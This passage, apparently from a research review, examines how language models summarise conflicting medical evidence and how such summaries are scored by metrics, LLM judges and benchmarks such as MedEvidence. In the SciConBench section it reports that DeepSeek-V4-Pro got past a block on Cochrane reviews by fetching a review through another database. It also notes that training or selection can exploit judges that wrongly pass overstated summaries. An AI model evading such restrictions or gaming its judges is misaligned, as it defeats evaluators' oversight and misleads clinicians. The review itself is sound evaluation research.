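| Pegasus | 71.4%, 67.6% | 0.568, 0.633 | 35.5% |
| GPT-4 | 64.0%, 64.0% | 0.628, 0.653 | 45.0% |

F1 rose for every model, but GPT-4 withheld nearly half its summaries without becoming more accurate on the rest, and Pegasus became less accurate. For 41% of reviews, none of GPT-4's five candidates matched the correct answer, so selection couldn't help even when the researchers supplied that answer. With ordinary beam search, which produces more similar candidates, Pegasus reached 77.4% accuracy but abstained on 44.7% of reviews.

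The majority vote is a more basic problem because it is a form of vote counting, which Cochrane advises against. In the five-trial example, three trials are significant, so the vote makes a significant effect the target result for the summary. The system would choose "Most trials show that the drug cuts hospital admissions" over a faithful summary that says the pooled result is compatible with no effect. If the model wrote only faithful candidates, the system might reject them all and abstain. A pooled estimate would be a better target, though it requires numbers from each trial.

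Abstaining also hides useful information. A doctor would learn more from "three small trials found a benefit but the two largest did not" than from no summary. In this system, an abstention means the candidates disagreed with the vote, which can happen when the evidence is strong and may not happen when it is weak.

A developer building such a selector now might replace RobotReviewer with an LLM judge, a language model that scores texts against written criteria. If the judge compares candidates in pairs, its verdicts can also depend on which candidate comes first. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the positions of two summaries reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent of four judges and in 53% for the least consistent. The developer could run each comparison in both orders and discard verdicts that reverse.

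### Order tests on newer models

Two recent studies of news summaries disagree about whether the order of the sources still matters. One of them, *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025), gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three articles about abortion: one supportive, one neutral and one opposed. The model wrote a neutral overview of each set in all six possible orders. The overview was closer in meaning to an article, as measured by BERTScore, when that article came first, and position accounted for 4% to 7% of the variation. Position had no significant effect on measures of shared wording or factual support. This suggests that order modestly shifts emphasis or framing, though an overview can resemble an article without taking its side.

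In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) found no significant effect of source order in 13 open models that summarised political news from left, centre and right. But they compared the average scores for each order. If a new order moves some summaries to the left and others to the right, the average can stay the same while many readers get a different account. DeYoung and colleagues measured the spread across orders for each set of sources, which would reveal such changes.

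Any order test also needs a control, because many models give varying answers even to identical input. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) included one for some of their tests in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*. In May 2026, they asked 18 models each question in six orders, rearranging answer options, passages, documents or images, and counted a "flip" if the answer changed at least once. Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped least, on an average of 13.4% of questions, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 19% for ChatGPT 5.5. When only the order of the evidence passages changed, the rates were 13%, 24% and 23%, respectively.

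As a control, Paruchuri and colleagues asked the same question six times with the passages in the same order. On a set of hard medical questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers flipped on 20% when the order varied and on 11% when it did not, so about half of the apparent order effect was ordinary randomness. They ran this comparison on only two Gemini models, and most of their questions had short answers, so the rates may not carry over to summaries.

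They also tried a simpler form of abstention, in which the model answers only if two runs agree. It answered 79.7% of the questions, and accuracy rose from 62.9% to 64.8%. This method doesn't need a measurement model or a target, but it would accept any overstatement the model makes consistently. Asking the model to rewrite the evidence in a standard form before answering reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's flips on medical questions from 30% to 18%, but slightly increased those of the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, from 26% to 30%.

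The order of the evidence can change a model's conclusion even when the model's probability estimates hardly change. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) reports a test in which models received clinical findings step by step and then made a diagnosis. Reordering the findings changed the final outcome in 29.0% to 52.9% of comparisons, depending on the model. For most of the models, even when different orders produced nearly the same probabilities, the outcomes differed 6.2% to 20.6% of the time.

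### Composition tests on newer models

Repeating a source adds no information, so it should not change a model's answer. Naphade (2026) tested this in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* with 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and about nine web documents for each. Four models changed their initial answer in 63% to 68% of cases when given up to ten different documents opposing it, and in 70% to 77% when given paraphrases of a single opposing document. One or two different documents were more persuasive than one or two paraphrases, at least for the largest open model, but paraphrases became more persuasive than different documents as more were added.

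Each paraphrase of a source increases its weight α in the weighted mean, although the source should count only once. If trial A had produced a journal article, a conference abstract and a press release, a summariser might treat it as three favourable trials. The effect was smaller when the model had first seen one document on each side. Naphade recommends removing duplicates before summarising, which would deal with the problem more directly.

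Naphade also removed documents one at a time to find which one most influenced the answer. When asked to name that document, Llama 3.1 70B was right for only 26% of questions. Removing studies and rerunning the summary is therefore a better way to find which study a conclusion depends on than asking the model.

An extreme version of the composition test reverses every source. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) asked models to write the conclusions of 81 medical meta-analyses from the abstracts of their studies. LLM judges scored each answer from 0 to 5 against the published conclusion. With the real abstracts, the seven models averaged between 2.55 and 3.16. When the researchers negated the factual claims in every abstract, the averages fell to about 1, lower than the same models scored with only the title. The models evidently relied more on the altered abstracts than on what they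 had learned in training.

Ha and colleagues count this as a failure to reject false evidence, but by DeYoung and colleagues' standard it is a success, because the conclusion changed with the evidence. Which view is right depends on the task. Someone who asks what a set of papers shows needs a summary that follows the papers, preferably with a warning if they contradict well-established findings. The test is easy because every source supported the new conclusion, so it does not show whether a model would soften its conclusion if two of five trials were removed.

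A test is more informative when it changes the balance of sources in steps. *MillStone* (2025) gives models no arguments on a contentious issue, arguments for one side only, three times as many for one side as for the other, or equal numbers for both. If the arguments were equally strong, a summariser that weighed them evenly would sound firmest in the one-sided case and least firm in the balanced one.

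A single average can still hide disagreement. If half the critics love a film and half hate it, its average rating can be the same as that of a film everyone finds mediocre. Huang and colleagues therefore use a measure called Ratio Fairness, which compares the mix of left, centre and right in the articles with the mix in the summary. They found that models gave too little space to centrist views and too much to partisan ones. However, their estimate of the summary's mix is rough because it treats a classifier's confidence in each label as that label's share of the content, and 60% confidence that a summary leans left doesn't mean that 60% of its content does.

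### Calculating the aggregate before writing

In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) combined critics' opinions before a model wrote the summary, whereas selection corrects a summary afterwards. Using the Rotten Tomatoes data, they had one model extract each critic's opinion on seven aspects of a film, such as plot and pacing. An algorithm then found the overall position that differed least from the critics' opinions, and a language model only put that position into words.

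GPT-4.1 scored the summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they preserved disagreement between critics. The small model Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.18 when it had to combine the reviews itself and 6.42 when it received the calculated result. GPT-5's score fell from 6.66 to 5.13 with the calculated result, although it got better at preserving whether each opinion was positive or negative. The calculation seems to help weak models most, and it may discard contrasts that a strong model would have noticed. It also gives all critics equal weight, whereas trials would need different weights.

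Another system, *REFER* (2025), also starts from a count of the opinions in the sources. One model checks a draft summary against the count and another revises it, so the system can repair a poor summary instead of withholding it. The result still depends on an accurate count, and matching a summary to a count is suitable for opinions but not for trials of different sizes.

*AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system that performs formal meta-analysis. Given a question about how persuasive LLMs are, the system found 28 records, kept 8 studies with 20 effect estimates and pooled them with a random-effects model. It then repeated the analysis, leaving out one item at a time, and the overall result changed little. The same check on the five trials, using fixed-effect pooling, would show that the result becomes significant only when trial D is left out, which is a reason to mention that trial in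 the summary.

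## Whether automatic scores agree with expert readers

Altering the sources tests whether a summary responds to the evidence, but the tester still needs a program to score each summary. RobotReviewer did this poorly in DeYoung and colleagues' medical tests. The more widely used scores did no better when Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023) compared them with human judgements in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*.

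### Six systems and four human judgements

The summaries came from a 2022 competition in which teams trained systems to write the conclusions of Cochrane reviews from the abstracts of the included studies. Wang and colleagues evaluated five entries and a baseline, all small models by today's standards. They were two versions of PRIMERA (called ITTC-1 and ITTC-2), two of BART, one of Longformer (LED), and SciSpace, which extracts important sentences before summarising them. Two annotators with undergraduate biomedical training compared about 100 summaries from each system with the reviewers' published conclusions.

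Their answers to eight questions gave four scores. Fluency measures how well the summary reads, and PIO measures whether its population, intervention and outcome match those in the published conclusion. Direction measures whether both texts report the same effect (positive, negative or none). Strength measures how closely they match in firmness, which ranges from "not enough evidence" to a strong claim.

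Both annotators read 70 of the summaries. They agreed well about direction, with a kappa of 0.78 for the generated summaries and 0.85 for the published conclusions. They also agreed well about strength for the generated summaries (0.77), but much less for the published conclusions (0.30). Even trained readers may find it hard to grade the cautious prose of human reviewers.

### What the scores compute

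ROUGE counts the words, or short runs of words, that a summary shares with a reference text, here the published conclusion. BERTScore, an embedding score, compares numerical representations of the words, so "cut" and "reduce" count as similar. The entailment-based score (NLI) uses a model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, but it only measures how similar that model's representations of the two texts are, not whether one text supports the other.

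The remaining two scores were designed for medical evidence. PIO-Overlap extracts the populations, interventions and outcomes from both texts and gives the share of the reference's items that also appear in the summary. Delta-EI uses a classifier to estimate the probability of each direction of effect for every pair of intervention and outcome, then adds up the differences between the summary's probabilities and the reference's. Lower is better, so a useful Delta-EI would correlate negatively with the human scores.

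| Human judgement | ROUGE | BERTScore | NLI | PIO-Overlap | Delta-EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | −0.014 | 0.000 | −0.026 | 0.043 | 0.066 |
| PIO | −0.010 | 0.022 | 0.053 | 0.358 | −0.080 |
| Direction | 0.007 | 0.036 | −0.011 | 0.033 | −0.060 |
| Strength | −0.035 | −0.033 | −0.063 | 0.050 | −0.054 |

The only sizeable correlation is between PIO-Overlap and human judgements of PIO, and it accounts for just 13% of the variation. Delta-EI's correlation with direction has the right sign but is negligible. Unreliable human labels probably don't explain this, because the annotators agreed about direction. Wang and colleagues still consider Delta-EI promising because summaries with the right direction tended to score slightly better. The near-zero correlations with strength are harder to interpret because the annotators agreed so little about the published conclusions.

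Rankings of the six systems show the same problem, though six is a small sample. ITTC-2 came first on both ROUGE and Delta-EI but last on direction and strength. Stock phrases may be part of the reason. "There is insufficient evidence to support the use" appeared in 65.1% of ITTC-2's summaries, while the most repeated eight-word phrase in the human conclusions appeared in 1.5%. LED, which ranked first on direction and strength, repeated its most common phrase in only 9.4%. A system that uses such a phrase regardless of the evidence will over-hedge whenever the evidence is clear, and the standard scores do not penalise this.

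### Changing "may" to "does"

Two sentences about the five-trial example show why word overlap misses overstatement:

> The drug may reduce hospital admissions in adults over one year.

> The drug does reduce hospital admissions in adults over one year.

If the first sentence is the reference, the second shares ten of its eleven words and scores 0.91 on ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words. It scores 0.80 on ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of neighbouring words. Yet in GRADE's wording, the change raises the certainty from low to high. A faithful paraphrase, "Adults given the drug for a year may have fewer hospital admissions", scores only 0.61 on ROUGE-1 and 0.19 on ROUGE-2.

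PIO-Overlap would also miss the change, because the patients, drug and outcome are the same in both sentences. Delta-EI is designed to detect changes in direction, and here only the certainty has changed. ROUGE can't detect a reversal either, because "The drug may increase hospital admissions in adults over one year" also scores 0.91.

Embedding scores have a similar weakness. When Ha and colleagues reversed the findings in every abstract, the average BERTScore of Gemini 2.5 Flash's conclusions fell only from 0.855 to 0.845. The average rose slightly for five of the other six models, whereas the LLM judges' scores fell sharply.

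### LLM judges and written rubrics

LLM judges can at least detect a complete reversal, and they are now the usual way to score research agents' reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) list 17 benchmarks that use them, then test one, a set of computer science questions called ScholarQA-CS2, against experts. Each question has a rubric listing the points a good answer should include. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores a report on how many of these points it covers, how relevant it is, and whether its citations support its claims.

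Five experts ranked reports from six systems by overall quality, giving 600 pairs to compare. The judge model agreed with an expert on which report was better, or that they tied, in 51.6% of pairs, while two experts agreed with each other in 55.0%. The judge's ranking of the systems by average score had a correlation of 0.40 with the experts' ranking (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order), but the correlation for individual reports was only 0.25. Other judge models gave similar results.

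These percentages depend heavily on which systems the researchers compare. The judge agreed with experts in 83.7% of pairs when researchers compared only the best and worst systems, but in 43.4% when they compared the two best. A high agreement rate may therefore mean only that the systems were easy to tell apart.

Overall preference is also a poor check on any one quality. In a smaller test with 60 pairs, experts' overall preferences matched the judge's coverage scores only 25.0% of the time. When the same experts rated coverage itself, agreement rose to 58.3%. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' earlier study of medical summaries, five raters' combined preferences put ITTC-2 second, although it ranked last on direction. A judge could match such preferences closely without detecting that a conclusion was reversed or overstated.

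In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked 80 claims against the cited passages. The judge agreed with them 69% of the time on whether the passages fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements the judge was more lenient, so it accepted about a quarter of all the claims as fully supported when a researcher did not. This is the most worrying result for anyone measuring overstatement. Some of the disagreement came from one system, Elicit, whose claims were confusing, and agreement rose to 75% without it.

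### Direction and certainty in medical summaries

LLM judges agree best with human readers when the question is narrow. In *MetaSyn*, Xie, Su and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 label the conclusions of AI-written meta-analyses as positive, negative or mixed. Eight students then compared 90 pairs of reports with the published conclusions. The judge agreed with the students 91.2% of the time about which report got the direction right, and the students agreed with one another 93.5% of the time. Both figures count matching ties as agreement, which makes high percentages easier to reach. The rank correlation of 0.82 between the judge's scores and the students' ratings is better evidence. An embedding-based score for the reports' inclusion criteria had a correlation of only 0.24.

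The three labels are too coarse to measure overstatement. "May reduce" and "reduces" would both count as positive. "Mixed" covers null results as well as conflicting ones, so a summary could call a well-established null result "conflicting" and still get the right label.

In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) had two doctors label 129 atomic claims from AI-written conclusions as supported, not supported or contradicted by a Cochrane review. A third doctor settled disagreements. GPT-5.4 mini agreed with the individual doctors about as well (average kappa 0.512) as they agreed with each other (0.519). Its agreement with the doctors was slightly higher than theirs with each other (0.695 against 0.658) on whether a conclusion covered each of the Cochrane reviewers' points.

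The doctors agree only moderately with each other, so matching them is a modest achievement. Jung and colleagues also chose the judge and its prompt by how well they performed on these same claims, which probably makes the judge look better than it is. Only 19 of the 129 claims contradicted the review, so a judge that caught 15 of them could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 54% to 94%. The labels also have no category for a claim with the right direction but too much certainty.

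Ha and colleagues had three LLM judges and three human annotators give each summary a single score from 0 to 5, then compared the two groups' averages. The annotators were pharmacists, biologists and biohealth graduates with about two years' experience. Across 20 meta-analyses, the correlation between the averages ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the summarising model and method. But even where the judges and annotators differed least, 95% of the differences were expected to fall between −1.18 and 1.46 points. The average scores of the seven summarising models spanned only 0.6 points when the models were given the real abstracts. A panel of LLM judges can be used to compare averages over many reviews, but it is a poor guide to which of two summaries of the same review is better. The rubric also combines the main finding, numbers, caveats and safety, so readers can't tell from a low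 score whether a summary was overstated or just incomplete.

Using more LLM judges may improve agreement with experts. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) reports that a jury of ten LLMs agreed with the majority view of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. But the task was to judge whether clinical summaries contained particular facts, which is easier than judging how firmly the evidence supports a conclusion. A review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), found no large controlled comparison of judge designs, so it remains unclear how much of the difference between these studies comes from the judges rather than the tasks.

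### Judges that penalise hedging

An LLM judge can also make overstatement worse by marking down cautious wording. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes a test in which judges received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. Adding phrases such as "I'm not sure" to correct answers from GPT-4 reduced the share that GPT-4o marked as correct from 92.7% to 73.7%. Human judges' accuracy hardly changed (87.3% without the phrases, 87.0% with them).

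The effect was larger when a judge chose between two models' answers. Llama 3 70B preferred the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% when those answers contained expressions of doubt. A developer who trained a summariser on these verdicts would teach it to stop hedging.

These judges are now old, and one of them, GPT-4 Turbo, showed little or no such bias. The phrases also express a model's doubt about its own answer, whereas "low-certainty evidence" describes the research. A current judge might score the two differently, but a developer would need to test that before relying on it.

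### Requirements for training and selection

Before using a score to train a summariser or choose among its outputs, a developer should check that the score falls when someone changes only the direction or certainty of a faithful summary, for example from "may reduce" to "does reduce" or from "reduces" to "has an unclear effect on". The score should also stay about the same when someone rephrases the summary without changing its meaning. ROUGE fails this test. The pairs of summaries it requires are easy to write, and the writer knows in advance whether the score should fall.

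The score should also agree with experts who rate the same property in individual summaries. A good correlation between system averages is not enough, because selection compares several summaries of the same studies. If the experts disagree among themselves, as Wang and colleagues' annotators did about strength, they need a clearer definition before anyone can validate a score against their ratings.

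Random errors in a judge's scores largely cancel out when a developer compares two systems over hundreds of reviews, but choosing summaries by their scores favours those the judge has wrongly passed. Suppose a judge passes one overstated summary in four, and a model writes five candidates that are all overstated. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one candidate passes is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%. Training can have the same effect on a larger scale, because the model learns wording that the judge wrongly passes. Experts should therefore check a sample of the summaries produced after training or selection, even if the scores agreed well with expert readers in earlier validation.

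## Comparing model conclusions with expert reviews

In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) introduced MedEvidence, a benchmark of 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. They gave 24 LLMs the studies behind each of the reviewers' conclusions and checked whether the models reached the same ones. Each question has a fixed set of answers, so nobody has to score the models' prose.

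### From a review to a question

Three annotators with one to five years of graduate education read the main results in each review's abstract and picked out statements comparing a treatment with a control. They turned each statement into a question about whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with the treatment. The model had to choose one of five answers: "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" (the reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a conclusion) or "insufficient data" (the studies had too little data on the outcome to analyse).

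The annotators then found the studies the reviewers had pooled. They kept a question only if studies carrying at least 75% of the weight in the meta-analysis reported usable numbers in the text the models would see. The models would see the full text of 114 of the 329 articles and the abstracts of the rest. Polzak and colleagues left out reviews with more than 12 studies, so the benchmark tests models on small bodies of evidence.

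One sample question asks whether closing a small hole in the heart with a device prevents strokes better than drugs do. The answer, from a 2015 review, is "no difference". None of the three trials found a significant benefit when comparing patients by their assigned treatment (p-values of 0.37, 0.34 and 0.08). The third found one when counting only patients who had followed the trial's plan, and when grouping patients by the treatment they actually received. Sixteen of the 24 models answered correctly. DeepSeek V3 gave weight to the third trial's extra analyses and chose "uncertain effect".

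### Scores and typical errors

DeepSeek V3 still had the highest overall accuracy, at 62.40% (95% interval 56.35% to 68.45%), and GPT-4.1 scored 60.40% (54.30% to 66.50%). Models with extra medical training did no better than the general models they came from, and most did worse.

The models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose and often confused with "no difference". Their accuracy also rose with the certainty of the evidence, which the reviewers had rated using GRADE. Polzak and colleagues also measured how many of a question's studies led to the review's answer when read alone. DeepSeek V3 scored 92.45% on questions where all the studies did and 41.21% where none did.

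Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack scepticism. A model that accepts each study's result at face value will be right only when the reviewers accepted it too. The table shows four questions that models got wrong, the first two from the original paper and the others from the expanded version that Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) published under the same title.

| Comparison and outcome | What the studies reported | Model's answer | Reviewers' answer |
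|---|---|---|---|
| Daily testing or self-isolation, Covid infections | One study, no significant difference | No difference | Uncertain effect |
| Methylphenidate or placebo, fatigue | One trial, significant improvement only in the drug group | Lower | No difference |
| Early or delayed HIV treatment, an inflammatory reaction | Two studies, one with a significantly higher risk | Higher | Uncertain effect |
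| Chest compressions without or with pauses for breaths, survival | Three trials, none with a significant difference | No difference | Higher |

In the Covid study, many schools had no test results for their staff and the intervals were wide, so the reviewers would not draw a conclusion. All 24 models had the full text, but none gave the reviewers' answer. The fatigue trial compared each group with its own starting point, whereas the reviewers made the comparison that matters, between the two groups. DeepSeek V3 repeated the trial's claim. In the HIV example, the reviewers pointed to the small number of cases and to assessors who knew which treatment each patient had received.

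The chest compression example is a different kind of error. Pooling the three trials gave a risk ratio for survival of 1.21 (1.01 to 1.46), a benefit that no single trial was large enough to detect. The model in effect counted how many trials found a significant benefit, which here led it to understate the evidence.

Polzak and colleagues also tried telling the models to act as Cochrane reviewers. The models first summarised each article's design and population and graded it using a table of evidence levels, then answered from the summaries. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. The five worst models improved, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. The table ranks evidence mainly by type of study, so it does little to distinguish well-run trials from badly run ones. The summaries may also have left out numbers that the models needed to answer.

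### How well the face-value explanation holds up

The contrast between 92.45% and 41.21% is weaker evidence than it seems, because DeepSeek V3 was also used to label which studies agreed with the review. Polzak and colleagues had it answer each question from one study at a time and counted the study as agreeing if the answer matched the reviewers'. When a question has only one study, the agreement score and the answer being graded therefore both come from the same model reading the same article. DeepSeek V3 would do well on the "full agreement" questions even if it were very good at appraising evidence. When two clinicians repeated the labelling on 50 questions each, they matched DeepSeek V3's labels 74% of the time.

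The questions on which no study agreed with the review are also a mixture. In some, like the Covid example, the reviewers distrusted a study, while in others, like the chest compressions, they trusted all the studies and found an effect by pooling them. Only the first kind tests scepticism, and the 41.21% figure combines both. The figure also means that DeepSeek V3 often reached the right answer when no single study supported it, which we would not expect if the model simply accepted each study's result.

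The models also had less information than the reviewers. An abstract rarely mentions that assessors knew who had received the treatment or that a third of the patients dropped out. The annotators had checked that the text given to the models included the numbers, but not that it revealed the flaws. A model that answers "higher" may therefore be reading the abstract correctly if the abstract mentions no problem. Full text helped the best models a little (DeepSeek R1 gained 4.8 percentage points), and the Covid example shows that models can miss flaws that are evident in the text they are given. Missing information explains some of the errors, but it is hard to say how many.

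For the 2026 version, three outside clinicians each answered 20 questions using the same material as the models, taking about ten minutes per question. They averaged 71.67%, and the best scored 75%. They led DeepSeek V3 by about two questions in 20, but the sample is too small to establish much of a gap. Their scores do suggest that doctors working quickly from abstracts would also miss many of the reviewers' conclusions.

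Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested the face-value explanation more directly in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* by changing the evidence so that a sceptical reader ought to object. They took the 203 MedEvidence questions with a clear answer and replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the studies with invented words, unrelated medical treatments, objects such as a SIM card, or dangerous substances such as mustard gas. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly gave the same answers as before. Even with a prompt that encouraged scepticism, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers rose by as much as 13 percentage points on average. Telling the models to answer as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer made no difference.

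These models clearly accept what they read, but Mo and colleagues varied the plausibility of the treatment, not the quality of the trials, whose sample sizes, intervals and methods stayed the same. A model that appraised the trials carefully and treated the question as an exercise would also have kept its answer. The best evidence that models overlook flaws in studies is still the individual cases that Polzak and colleagues checked by hand, which show that it happens but not how often.

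### Expert reviews as a standard of correctness

MedEvidence treats the reviewers' conclusion as the correct answer and simplifies it to one of five labels. Like the three labels in Xie and colleagues' test, these do not separate "reduces" from "may reduce", so a model can turn low-certainty evidence into a firm claim and still get full marks. The annotators also discarded conclusions in which the reviewers had found a difference but were very uncertain about it, although a model could overstate these most.

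The five-trial example shows how much depends on the reviewers' wording. One team might write that the drug "may slightly reduce" admissions, which is coded as "lower". Another might note that the pooled interval includes no effect and report "no significant difference", which is coded as "no difference". A third, worried about unpublished trials, might call the effect too uncertain to judge. A model that agreed with one team would be wrong by the standard of the other two, even though all three used the same numbers. The heart question has the same problem, since three non-significant results do not show that two treatments work equally well.

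Sometimes a model's explanation contains a useful detail that the official answer omits. One question is whether two doses of a cholera vaccine, "with or without a booster dose", lower the risk of cholera at two years compared with placebo. The correct answer is "lower". DeepSeek V3's explanation included the short average follow-up in one of the two trials (18 weeks) and the results of the other, in which two doses alone gave no protection but adding a booster gave 61%. The model then compared two doses with three instead of with placebo, and wrongly answered "higher". Even so, the result for two doses alone would matter to a patient who was offered no booster.

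The scoring was also strict about format. DeepSeek V3 correctly concluded that an antiseptic for the umbilical cord lowers newborn deaths, but lost the mark, apparently because it put "lower" in bold. Eight of the models, including both versions of Llama 4, gave a valid answer less than 60% of the time, so their scores partly measure whether they followed instructions.

Cochrane reviews are still a better standard than most. The reviewers read the full studies and explain their judgements, so a tester can see why a model and a review disagree. Jung and colleagues cite earlier research showing that most Cochrane conclusions stay the same when reviewers update them. A benchmark would test overstatement better if it kept the certainty rating in the answer and accepted more than one label where qualified reviewers would differ.

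### Scores for newer systems

Polzak and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, and the 2026 version of their paper added only the open model GPT-oss-120B, which did worse than DeepSeek V3 whether the questions came with abstracts, full texts or a mixture. Showing models a few solved examples raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 44.8% to 63.2% but lowered DeepSeek V3's from 62.4% to 57.5%. The 62% ceiling therefore comes from an earlier generation of models. Current models may well exceed it, but nobody appears to have published MedEvidence scores for the leading models of late 2026.

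Jung and colleagues tested newer systems on a harder task, in which the model has to find the studies itself and write a full conclusion. Their benchmark, SciConBench, had grown to 9,214 questions by October 2026. They blocked access to the Cochrane reviews, because a model that finds the review can copy its conclusion. The block has to be updated as models find ways around it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, recalled a review's identifier from memory and used it to fetch the article from another database, until the researchers blocked that method too.

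They split each conclusion into atomic claims and calculated two scores. Precision is the share of the model's claims that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. If the review supports six of ten claims and contradicts one, precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Recall is the share of the reviewers' claims that the model's conclusion covers. The final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

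The best of eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, reached an F1 of only 0.337. Blocking access to the reviews lowered scores by 0.020 to 0.172, depending on the system. Consumer tools such as Google AI Overview and OpenEvidence scored between 0.361 and 0.522, but they could look up the reviews. F1 falls when a model contradicts the reviewers, but also when it leaves out a secondary outcome or adds a true fact that the review does not mention, so a low score does not measure overstatement.

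In any test that uses published reviews, a model may answer from memory rather than from the articles it is given. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) reports that GPT-5's accuracy on questions from systematic reviews rose from 59.1% for the least cited reviews to 79.1% for the most cited, which suggests that it had learned the influential findings better. Memory helped little on MedEvidence in 2025. Without the articles, DeepSeek V3 scored 32.4%, about what it would have scored by answering "no difference" every time. Newer models may remember more, so a high score today would need to be checked by also testing the model without the articles.

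### Grading one paper at a time

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports a more favourable result from a test in which models appraised individual papers. GPT-5, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash assessed 24 papers on whether a virus related to one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. The evidence on this question conflicts. Three experts from a panel of seven also read each paper. The experts and the models filled in a detailed questionnaire, which included rating the strength of the paper's evidence from 1 to 5.

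Most of the models' ratings for strength of evidence matched the experts' consensus or differed from it by one point. The Gemini models tended to rate the evidence as slightly stronger than the experts did, and GPT-5 tended to rate it as slightly weaker. Across the whole questionnaire, adding GPT-5 or GPT-5 Nano to the three experts did not change the level of agreement, while adding either Gemini model lowered it.

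The paper treats the difference between the groups' strength ratings as not significant, but its overall test gave a p-value of 0.0197, below its own threshold of 0.05. With only 24 papers, even a clearly non-significant result would not prove that models and experts give similar ratings.

The Gemini models rated the strength of evidence much as the experts did, but they were much more lenient than the experts when judging whether a paper met ten criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. One paper reported only that breast cancer rates varied with the size of mouse populations. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 8 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 10, whereas the experts' scores across all the papers were mostly between 0 and 4. The models identified the paper's findings correctly but overstated this single source by treating indirect evidence as proof of cause.

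All four models were poor at finding contradictions within a paper. A human checker had found 13. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found one of these, and the other two models found none. When the researchers supplied only the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 11. The models probably had trouble picking out the relevant details from a long text. The researchers instead blame the limits of the models' context windows, but all four could take in a whole paper. GPT-5 also found five contradictions that the human had missed, and reported two others that it had made up or misread.

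### Weighing 102 articles

Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) tested synthesis on a much larger scale in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* Their benchmark was a published, manually written review of 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The review classes 18 of the articles as substantial and the other 84 as mentioning the term only in passing. In July and August 2026, the researchers gave all 102 articles to Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and NotebookLM (Gemini 3.5).

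The tools first had to classify each article. All three correctly labelled the 18 substantial ones, but Codex also labelled 79% of the passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. A synthesis that relied on these labels would give many articles far too much weight.

Each tool then wrote a synthesis on ten themes, and two experts rated it on five criteria from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had produced it. Average scores for accuracy ranged from 3.6 to 4.3. Scores for insight were lower, between 2.3 and 2.5 from one expert and between 3.2 and 4.2 from the other. On the theme of where the literature agrees, all three tools used more confident wording than the articles justified. NotebookLM's synthesis described an "absolute consensus", although the prompt included an instruction not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it.

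One synthesis described the plume as warm and moist, as do several of the articles, but the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. A tool that gives passing mentions the same weight as careful studies can present an error repeated in many articles as agreement. Checking the citations would not catch such an error.

The experts' ratings are a weak basis for comparing the tools. The two experts gave identical scores only 24% of the time, and the one who had led the original review gave scores almost a point higher on average. That expert ranked Claude Code first, while the other ranked Codex first. Al Kalbani and colleagues ran each tool once, with one prompt that penalized errors and did not ask for interpretation. The experts also did not rate a human-written synthesis in the same blind test, so the scores do not show how far the tools' syntheses fall short of a human's.

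### Whether weighing many studies is a separate skill

A model can grade every study correctly and still get the synthesis wrong. In the five-trial example, it could correctly judge every trial to be well run and then just count how many trials supported each conclusion. Synthesis also requires deciding how much each source should count, as the passing mentions show, and combining results that differ in size. The questionnaire on the cancer papers tested neither of these skills, because the models saw each paper separately.

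In MedEvidence, accuracy showed no clear trend with the number of studies, and no model reached 60% even on questions with a single study. Accuracy fell as the total length of the articles grew, except in the largest models. Models from early 2025 had difficulty appraising even one study, and long texts seem to have caused them more trouble than having to combine several studies.

GPT-5 may therefore have done well on the cancer papers because it is a better model, because the questionnaire was detailed, or because it only had to agree with a panel to within a point, which is easier than matching one exact label. To separate these explanations, a tester could have the same model grade each study in a review and then write the conclusion, and compare its grades and conclusion with the reviewers' own. Cochrane reviewers already publish their assessment of each study alongside the pooled result,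 so the data for this test exists.

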